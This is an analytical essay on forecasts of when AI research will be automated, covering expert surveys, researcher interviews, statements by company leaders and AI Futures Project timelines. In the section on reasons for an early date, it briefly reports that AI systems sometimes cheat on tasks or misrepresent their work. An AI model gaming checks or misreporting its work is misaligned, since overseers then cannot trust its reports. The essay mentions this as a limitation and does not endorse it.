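Both forms of the question give a 50% chance that truck drivers' work will be automated within ten years. For surgeons, one form puts the 50% point at 30 years and the other at 50. For AI researchers, the fixed-probabilities form puts it at 50 years, but the fixed-years form gives only a 10% chance by then. The date for AI researchers depends most on how the question was asked, so it is the least certain of the four. AI researcher is also last in both columns.

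Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on forecasting, so they combined the two. The effect isn't limited to experts. It also appeared when AI Impacts tested many of the questions on workers from an online job site. One plausible cause is that fixed-probabilities questions require a year for a 90% chance, even from respondents who doubt the chance will ever get that high, while fixed-years questions let them answer 0% for all three years.

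### One paper and the whole job

Respondents in 2023 put the task of researching and writing a good machine learning paper 19 years away, while respondents in 2016 put automation of the occupation of AI researcher 80 to 124 years away. The two questions differ in several ways, and there is no published 2023 figure for the occupation, so the size of the gap in that year is uncertain.

| | The paper-writing task | The occupation "AI researcher" |
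|---|---|---|
| Quality | A leading conference could accept the paper | Better than human workers |
| Cost | Any cost a rich laboratory could bear | Cheaper than human workers |
| What counts as feasible | A top laboratory could build the system in less than a year | Unaided machines can do the job |
| Scope | One study, on a question that someone else has chosen | The whole job |
| Other items alongside it | Three tasks drawn at random from a list of 39 | Truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson |
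| Respondents in 2023 | About 250 | Up to 774 |

The task is easier in most of these respects. Its description also lacks the word "routinely", which the theorem-proving task includes, so a system that only occasionally produced an acceptable paper could arguably pass.

The job and task questions also appeared in different contexts. In the 2022 questionnaire, the jobs were on the first of seven pages and the tasks were on the fifth, after questions about superhuman machines and their consequences. AI Impacts changed the order somewhat in 2023. Someone who has just estimated ten years for truck drivers may feel that AI researchers should get a much higher number, while someone judging the paper-writing task might have seen it alongside laundry or poker.

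The respondents were mostly different people, although random assignment should make the groups similar. The AI researcher question also had the highest skip rate in the 2023 survey. In the fixed-probabilities version, 90.3% of those who saw the question answered it, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. The published date is too early if those who skipped it thought the answer was "never", but their absence may not matter if they found the job hard to define.

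HLMI has the same strict standard as the occupation and covers every task, including those that the occupation adds to the paper, such as choosing research questions and repairing a failed training run. Respondents put HLMI 24 years away, only five years after the paper, so by their own estimates the extra scope and the stricter standard together add about five years. Most of the gap between the paper and AI researcher must therefore come from whatever makes people give later dates for occupations in general.

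The paper-writing task also weakens one defence of the late dates, that respondents who think about a particular job notice difficulties that respondents to a general question overlook. Writing a paper is a particular task that the respondents do themselves, yet they gave it a date close to the one for HLMI.

### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers by least squares, then average the curves. Either step might add to the delay.

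The fitted curve has to fill in a lot when the event is far away. Suppose that someone gave the median fixed-years answers for AI researcher in 2016, which were 0%, 1% and 10%. The following gamma curve fits them almost perfectly:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/45) × [1 + t/45 + (t/45)²/2]

The fitted curve reaches 50% after about 120 years, but the respondent gave no estimate for any year after the fiftieth. Two other standard curves through the 1% and 10% points, the Weibull and the lognormal, reach 50% after about 104 and 154 years. So for half of the sample, a date in the next century can depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which the respondents never saw.

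A gamma curve that misses one of the three points can also distort an answer badly. Adamczewski found one respondent whose 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. Adamczewski therefore refitted the 2023 answers with curves that match every point exactly. The aggregate forecasts barely changed, so the choice of a gamma curve does not explain the late dates. Still, any curve has to extend the fixed-years answers past the last year in the question.

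Averaging the curves has a larger effect, at least in principle. Imagine five respondents whose 50% dates are 10, 20, 30, 300 and 1,000 years away. Give each an exponential curve, which is the simplest kind of gamma curve. A respondent with a 50% date of m years then puts the chance within t years at

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

After 44 years the five chances are as follows.

| Respondent's own 50% date | Chance within 44 years |
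|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% |
| 20 years | 78% |
| 30 years | 64% |
| 300 years | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 3% |
| **Average** | **50%** |

Averaging the respondents' probabilities puts the 50% date about 44 years away, although the median respondent said 30 years and a majority said 30 or less. The two sceptics add almost nothing to the average, so the other three must average 79% before the whole group reaches 50%.

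The method limits the influence of any one sceptic. Some real respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100,000,000 years. If the last of the five respondents in the example had answered "never", the pooled date would have moved only from 44 years to 45, because that respondent's 3% chance could fall by at most three points. Averaging the dates would have given 272 years in the original example and 20 million with the "never". Among real respondents to the fixed-probabilities version in 2023, the median 50% date for FAOL was 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years, which three answers of "never" would be enough to produce.

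The distortion grows at higher probabilities. In the example, the middle respondent's forecast reaches 80% after 70 years, while the pooled curve reaches it after about 520. Adamczewski's figures for the real FAOL forecast show the same pattern, with a 50% date of 2110 (slightly different from the published 2116) and an 80% date of 2843.

At low probabilities, averaging can make a date earlier. The aggregate forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years after the survey. But the median respondent expected a 10% chance to be reached in 40 years in the fixed-probabilities version and gave a 10% chance within 50 years in the fixed-years version. The aggregate reaches 10% decades earlier because a minority of respondents gave high chances to early dates. Anyone who uses the 10% year to judge how much warning there might be is relying mainly on that minority's answers.

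In the 2023 survey, averaging apparently delayed the 50% dates very little. Adamczewski replaced the mean of the curves with their median, which limits the influence of extreme opinions, and the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL stayed almost the same. This is probably because respondents were so divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave FAOL a chance near zero and another gave it a chance near 100%. When two such groups are about equal in size, the mean is close to 50%, and the median jumps from low to high at around the same time. The pooled date for the five imaginary respondents moves so much because they are less evenly divided.

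Adamczewski plotted the same comparison for AI researcher. The median curve again started below the mean and later overtook it, but Adamczewski did not print the years in which the curves reached 50%. In 2016, the typical answer to the fixed-probabilities version was 50 years, and the aggregate was at least 80. Averaging may account for some of that difference, but the fixed-years answers probably account for more.

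### The impossible dates of 2016

The 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia predicted an earlier date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for automation of the AI researcher's job, although FAOL includes that job. Their dates and those from the other regions appear below, rounded and given in years from 2016.

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
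| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| FAOL | 131 | 169 | 104 |

The obvious explanation is the group's small size, perhaps fifteen people for each form of the question. For the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues had 68 respondents from Asia.

But a small sample alone can't make FAOL reach 50% before AI researcher. In any year, a consistent respondent gives FAOL no higher a chance than AI researcher. If the same people answer both questions and all of them are consistent, the average for FAOL can't be higher either, however small the group. So either some respondents contradicted themselves, some skipped one of the questions, or the fitted curves distorted their answers. In a small sample, a few such cases could reverse the order for a whole region.

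Careless answers were common enough to make this believable. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. Grace and colleagues removed those answers but had no comparable rule for contradictions between questions.

The conflict with HLMI is much larger than this five-year reversal. Respondents from Asia put HLMI at 30 years, slightly before surgeon and 79 years before AI researcher. North Americans put HLMI 50 years before AI researcher. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could have contributed. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023, which was about as large even though both groups were far bigger.

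### How much of the late date remains

Question wording could explain most of the gap between a date around the end of the century and one in the 2040s. Taken at face value, the 2023 respondents' answers about HLMI imply at least a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automatable by 2047. The fixed-probabilities answers alone give 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone give 2057. The date for the paper-writing task, 2042, falls in the same range.

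The earlier dates could still be wrong. Respondents might have underestimated how much "every task" covers, which would make the HLMI date too early. But the HLMI answers come from the larger group, and they agree with what respondents said about a piece of research they know well. The occupation answers conflict with both, so they are more likely to be mistaken. Conference authors in 2023 probably expected their own work to be automated around the 2040s, though they disagreed widely, and the much later date seems to mostly reflect how they respond to questions about occupations.

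Question wording does not explain why company insiders expect AI research to be automated within a few years, since even the fixed-probabilities version gives a date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The HLMI date is only an upper limit for AI research, so respondents might have expected AI research to be automated well before everything else. But they gave little sign of this, since they put the paper-writing task only five years before HLMI.

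The order of the four jobs is much more robust than the years. AI researcher came last in both forms of the question and in all three regions in 2016. An effect that lengthens the predicted time for every occupation by a similar factor doesn't change the order, and neither does averaging if most respondents agree on the order. The 2016 rankings that place AI researcher after HLMI and after every individual task are much less secure, because the difference in wording alone could have produced them.

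## Reasons researchers give for expecting their own work to be automated late or early

The surveys recorded when respondents expected automation but not why. A respondent who thinks machines lack imagination and one who expects a shortage of computing power can give the same year. Three small interview studies recorded the reasons. None used a random sample, and the oldest interviews date from March 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. The arguments in these studies are therefore more useful than the number of people who made each one.

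### Who the interviewers spoke to

In the interviews published in August 2024, Owen also asked the eight researchers how AI would change their work over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could cover half or more of their work at the time. Two expected modest help from better coding assistants, and the other four expected something in between. All eight thought AI would take over coding and debugging before forming hypotheses or interpreting results. So far, the two who expected the most automation look closest to being right, since Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding.

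Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had previously worked at such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether that would lead to further speedups, which milestones would show that this was happening, and what governments should do about it.

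Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this is little evidence of when they expected it to happen. The recruitment also favoured people interested in the subject. Seven interviewees had written papers on self-improving AI or automated research, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations.

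In Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), interviewees disagreed mainly over whether today's methods are enough to automate AI research. Of the 21 with a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers. Company researchers mostly held this view. Academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough was needed, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. One professor, however, saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher disliked talk of a sudden threshold because the change already under way looked gradual.

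Interviewees gave several explanations for the divide between university and company researchers. They said that believers in an intelligence explosion tend to leave universities for the companies, where people have watched one objection after another fail. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea at a university risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies need to impress investors.

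The third study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI progress would be if thirty digital copies, all thinking thirty times as fast as a person, replaced each employee of their company. Although this would multiply mental labour by 900, they guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

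### Reasons for a late date

**Research taste.** In 15 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, the researcher distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought machines could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student suggested this might last because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even people with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones.

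The last point also weakens the argument, because a machine has to beat human workers, and if experienced humans can't reliably predict which research ideas will work, the standard is not very high. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems already do this better than human experts in some situations. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, since choosing among existing ideas is easier than thinking of a new way to train models. But most AI researchers never start a new paradigm. The claim that AI research can't be automated until machines have revolutionary ideas applies to the best few researchers, while the surveys asked about the whole occupation.

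**Long and costly experiments.** Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews. Most of Forethought's interviewees considered the running time of experiments the main constraint. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. For example, one interviewee said training on human feedback might not improve a model as small as GPT-2 but still improve GPT-3.

The time that training runs take is a good reason to expect slow progress after machines have taken over AI research. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to take over late, because a three-month run lasts three months whether a person or a machine starts it. When Forethought's interviewees were told to imagine a fully automated company, they saw the same bottleneck.

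Costly experiments could still delay automation indirectly, because developers who want a system to learn research by trial and error have to let it attempt many projects, each of which uses computing power. Three of Owen's interviewees also worried that research agents would be expensive to run, in which case companies might prefer to spend the computing power on experiments. Running costs matter because the surveys' definition requires machines to be cheaper than people. But AI researchers are very well paid, so a machine that replaces one can cost far more than a machine that replaces a shop assistant and still meet the definition. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, a former company researcher, suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in salary.

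AI systems improve fastest where a computer can mark their answers. As Field points out, there is no answer key for which hypothesis is worth a year's work, and even the right choice may take a long time to confirm. Two of Owen's interviewees said that much of what they know, such as how to deal with faults in a large computing cluster, never appears in papers, so models have had little chance to learn it. Four interviewees raised concerns about reliability. If a person has to check everything an AI system does, checking can take as long as doing the work.

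The missing know-how may be the easiest of these problems to fix, because AI companies can record how their own staff work. Feedback is also better than it first appears for some kinds of research. Field describes a setup built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. This suits short experiments with one number to improve, but is much less help in deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

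Some forecasters also give the most weight to open-ended work. In its 2025 pilot study, METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI systems had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought that better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would give them little new information, partly because many already expected such scores by 2027.

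Some people expect AI research to be automated late because it seems to require general intelligence. A startup founder in Field and colleagues' study, for example, argued that current models are "spiky", excellent at mathematics but much weaker at creative writing, and that a system trying to improve itself might get stuck wherever it lacked competence.

However, human AI researchers also have uneven abilities. They don't need to know how to wire a house or calm a frightened patient, and they often build systems that can do things they can't. The people who wrote the first Go programs to beat the world's best players could not have beaten those players themselves. Similarly, an AI system might improve the next model's poetry without writing good poetry itself, if it could set up the right training and find a way to judge the results. Judging the results is the hard part, so this objection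 is largely about taste and feedback.

### Reasons for an early date

Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. They point out that it is mainly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, and that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. Field gives similar reasons and adds that better AI is a tool for building better AI.

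The weakest of these reasons is that the work is digital. This explains why AI research might be automated before surgery or electrical work, which involve manual work, but not why it would be automated before other desk jobs, such as translation and tax advice.

AI research is easier to check automatically than much other office work. Code runs or crashes, and a new training method either raises a test score or doesn't. Field adds that the engineers who build AI systems are better judges of research than of poetry. But a program can run perfectly and still answer a pointless question, which one of Forethought's interviewees counted as a kind of bug. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so passing a test doesn't always mean the work was done properly. Automatic checks are most useful for coding and debugging, so they are a strong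 reason to expect most of a researcher's hours to be automated early, but a weaker reason to expect the whole job to be.

The companies' determination can't be enough by itself either. Developers worked on self-driving vehicles for years, yet conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave a later date for automating truck driving than those surveyed in 2016. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why such products are slow to develop. A self-driving car's makers can't learn from its failures until it drives in real traffic, and the public may not want to take part in the experiment.

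AI companies have fewer of these problems when they automate their own research. Their staff can try out a new agent the day it is ready, and a bad experiment usually wastes only computing time. They also know the job, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies have far less expertise in every other field than in AI. The strongest case for an early date combines these points: AI research has enormous effort, quick testing, and developers who do the job themselves, and few other occupations have all three.

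### Whether AI research has to come last

Another argument for a late date is that once machines can do all AI research, they will quickly build systems that can do everything else. No job can then outlast AI research by much, so AI research must be among the last jobs to be automated.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Let R be the year in which AI research becomes fully automatable and L the year in which the last job does. If every other job follows within g years, then

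L ≤ R + g

Suppose the feedback loop from automating AI research leads to the automation of all remaining jobs within three years. If AI research is automated in 2030, the last job will be automated by 2033, and AI research could have been the first. If AI research is automated in 2090, the last job will be automated by 2093, but nearly every other job could have been automated decades earlier. The argument therefore supports only the claim that AI research will be automated shortly before whatever jobs are then left, and doesn't show how many jobs will be automated before it.

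A better argument for ranking AI research last relies on partial automation. *AIs accelerating AI research* raises the possibility that lesser models will greatly speed up AI research before any system can do all of it. If AI does 95% of the work at a company and a few people still choose the directions, the company might produce systems that take over law, accounting and surgery while those people keep their jobs. AI research would then be the last occupation to become fully automatable, but this might happen very soon, so someone could accept both the conference authors' ranking and the insiders' timetable.

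Physical jobs could also come well after AI research, which would make g large. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a shortage of real-world data severely limits robotics, and faster thinking doesn't make a robot arm collect data faster. Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation among what could hold back even superhuman AI. A law against robot electricians would delay only adoption, which the surveys' definition ignores. But it would still take time to design a capable robot, test it in real houses and make it cheaper than an electrician.

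Forecasters disagree strongly about how much an acceleration in AI research would affect the rest of the world. METR also asked its two panels about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking both panels to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast didn't close the gap. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers, as well as human intervention. With 18 participants, the result is only suggestive, but it shows that people can accept that AI research would accelerate and still doubt that the rest of the world would keep up.

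Conference authors have answered related questions since 2016. Some estimated how likely certain developments would be within 2 years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Grace and colleagues report the median estimates.

| Chance of the development after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
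| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These questions measure time from HLMI, when no tasks are left to automate, so they don't directly measure how long other jobs would last after AI research is automated. But HLMI can't arrive before machines can do AI research, so an explosion within two years of automated AI research would also come no later than two years after HLMI. A consistent respondent who gives a 20% chance of an explosion by two years after HLMI therefore can't give a higher chance of one within two years of automated AI research, unless they counted only acceleration that begins after HLMI.

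The typical conference author thus thinks that automated AI research is unlikely to transform technology almost at once, but that a transformation is likely within a few decades of HLMI. Neither view implies that AI research will be automated last. A slow intelligence explosion would leave plenty of time for other jobs to be automated after AI research, and in a fast one they could all follow within a few years, even if AI research went first.

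These answers also fit the "about even chance" that respondents gave to the argument for a tenfold acceleration in less than five years, which lies between the 2-year and 30-year figures. The answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while the aggregate forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Respondents seem to expect HLMI sooner without having changed their views on what would follow it.

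### How people judge their own jobs

AI researchers may also expect their job to be automated late simply because it is theirs. They know the difficulties of their own work in detail but may know only the outline of a surgeon's. Several surveys of other workers appear to show the same tendency. *Debating the Future of Work*, an article on Spanish workers, describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of American workers expected robots and computers to replace a large part of human labour, while 80% expected their own jobs to continue with little change for 50 years. In Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), a survey of 4,135 American adults, most workers had little concern that machines would do their own jobs in their lifetimes, although they considered certain other jobs more at risk.

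The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a panel of about 1,300 American household heads, found that the gap still existed in December 2025. Ten per cent of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

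These comparisons are weaker evidence of bias than they look. If AI eliminates one job in ten in every industry, workers should expect layoffs in their industry and still think their own job is probably safe. Low concern about one's own job can even be accurate. *Debating the Future of Work* also cites a German survey in which 13% of employees thought a machine was likely to replace them, close to one research estimate of 12% for the country.

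A fairer test is to ask people the same question about their own occupation and others, then compare their answers with an outside estimate. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) did this with German tax advisers, who estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated in 2024. They rated tax advisers and auditors as less exposed than tax clerks and certified tax assistants. That ranking favors their own profession, but expert ratings put the occupations in much the same order. Most of the advisers underestimated the potential for automation in all four occupations, so their mistake was about automation in general rather than just their own work.

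Researchers may also expect their own work to be automated late because it is prestigious. *Predicting the Future of Work* collected judgements of 542 occupations from 4,388 people and found that a job's prestige was a key but often misleading predictor of how automatable they thought it was. But prestige alone can't explain why conference authors ranked AI researcher so late, because they expected surgeons, whose job is also prestigious, to be automated much earlier.

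*What is Work For?* (2026) reports that workers in Britain and the United States consider AI worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and India consider it worse for themselves than for society. It also reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI could replace their own job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Experience with AI seems to make people more worried about their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Workers who use it at work put the chance at 25%, compared with 18% for those who don't. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage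 points higher. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings so far, so these workers may be too worried. The workers were also estimating job loss, which can come well before or after full automation.

None of these surveys directly tests whether AI researchers see their own job differently than outsiders do. That would require another group, such as surgeons, to estimate when AI Impacts' four occupations will be automated. A preference for their own kind of work could still partly explain researchers' late forecasts, especially as so many conference authors named scientific and technical jobs when asked which would be automated last. But people don't always think their own job is the hardest to automate, since many researchers at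 AI companies expect theirs to be among the first automated. Hartley and colleagues' results suggest this may be because company researchers spend their days watching AI do the technical core of their work.

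## What people inside the AI companies forecast

Clark's forecast is the clearest from inside an AI company because it has both a date and a probability. Most other senior insiders state a goal or say automated AI research is close without naming a year. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group of specialist forecasters that includes a former OpenAI researcher. In November 2026 its members moved their expected date to 2027.

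### What the leaders have said

Accounts of Clark's forecast differ on whether he predicts that AI will build its own successor or only that it will be able to. Axios described a model that will train its own successor. According to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, Clark sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor, without any human help, before 2029. A forecast about capability is closer to the surveys' questions, because it could come true even at a company that never let its model build a successor.

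Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's essay of June 2026, which is more cautious and describes AI that builds its own successor as neither achieved nor inevitable. The essay's timeline of how work at the company has changed ends with agents building and training models themselves, a stage dated "20XX?".

OpenAI's goal is to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. When Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the plan in October 2025, he added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the planned system as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing a researcher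 that works under human supervision. Both descriptions could fit a system that plans and finishes projects while people merely approve them. The newer description would also fit a system that needs much more help, so OpenAI could meet its goal before the occupation became fully automatable.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) states a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems improve themselves. Pachocki thinks the systems of the next few years will increasingly drive their own development, but gives no year for the automation of AI research. In Pachocki's view, progress comes mainly from computing power, and new algorithms are largely discoveries made along the way. If that is right, AI systems may not need exceptional research taste to keep the field moving, but replacing human researchers would also add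 less than one might expect, because their ideas were never the main source of progress. Pachocki concedes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score. The ability to choose research directions is hard to score.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. The essay's most specific date is for a cyberattack, not for research. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also hopes that a slowdown could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which would matter much less if those levels were decades away.

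Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the definition, in which models autonomously build their successors, which build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes AI can't do this yet but may be able to "in the near future". An earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, describes Amodei as expecting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

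For Google DeepMind, the closest equivalent is a forecast about AGI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. AGI would presumably be able to do AI research, but the term is too loosely defined to give a date for automating that one occupation.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date | How likely |
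|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | No probability |
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | "True automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | A goal |
| Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI creates its own successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | September 2026 | AI increasingly drives its own development | Next few years | "Likely" |
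| Amodei, Anthropic | November 2026 | AI builds successor after successor without people | "Near future" | "May be capable" |

These statements probably make insiders look more united than they are. A company researcher who thinks automation is fifteen years away has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to ask. The leaders also have doubts, since Clark and Pachocki co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which lists things that could slow the feedback loop.

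### Extending the trend in task length

Another main reason for early dates is a trend that, unlike Pachocki's private internal results, anyone can check. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If the trend holds, Anthropic expects AI systems to be able to do tasks that take weeks in 2027. Chan and colleagues extend a similar trend and tentatively suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

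If a system starts with a time horizon of h₀ hours and the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

If AI systems could do 12-hour tasks in March 2026 and that length doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,300 hours by mid-2028, or roughly eight months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it will reach about 170 hours, or one month. A forecaster who distrusts the recent acceleration would therefore still expect AI systems to do substantial research tasks by 2028, but much shorter ones.

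It is harder to defend the inference that a system able to complete long tasks could do a whole job. METR usually measures the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and most of the tasks are software tasks with a clear test of success. A system could finish an eight-month project of that kind and still be poor at deciding which project to start.

### The employees' statement and Anthropic's staff survey

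In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include Amodei, Clark, Pachocki, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

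The statement is good evidence that concern about automated AI research extends well beyond a few executives and is shared across rival companies, but it is poor evidence for any particular year. Its key sentence is about what the companies believe, not what each signatory believes, and "could be close" gives no date or probability. An employee who expected automation in 2040 might still sign, since international agreements take a long time to prepare. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of staff agree, because people chose whether to sign, and those who didn't may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it.

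Some of the personal comments go further than the statement. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks the companies have nearly built AI that surpasses the most capable humans by almost any measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. But only 76 signatories left comments, and people with strong views were presumably more likely to write one.

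In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups, both polled in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they seem to disagree mostly about how fast it will improve.

The survey shows that optimism about AI is normal among the Anthropic employees who responded, not just among the company's leaders. It can't show what staff at other companies think, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to join Anthropic. The question also wasn't about the automation of AI research. An AI system could make one great discovery while scientists chose the problem and ran the laboratory, and AI systems could take over AI research, which is mostly competent engineering, without making such a discovery. The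 91% figure still makes it likely that many of these employees expect AI research to be automated early.

### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, are forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Both worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues then considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. A forecaster's median can be later than the most likely year if they think the event might take decades.

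The group forecasts three milestones, and it defines the first two by choices that an AI company would make.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
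| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The definition of SAR compares machines working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach SAR and still employ human researchers if they added something to what the machines did.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This reduction was based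 on his judgement about what the measure means rather than on the trend.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who said automated AI research was coming even sooner, but noted that many other researchers expected it to take longer. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think it possible is some evidence for it.

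The August update made only small changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
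| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agreed on the earliest plausible date, but the dates by which they were 90% confident it would happen differed by forty years. Lifland gave a 10% chance that machines would not, under the definition, have replaced human software engineers by late 2070.

Part of the August forecast came from a simple model of coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ today, the excess doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of u*, the wait in months is

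t = d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

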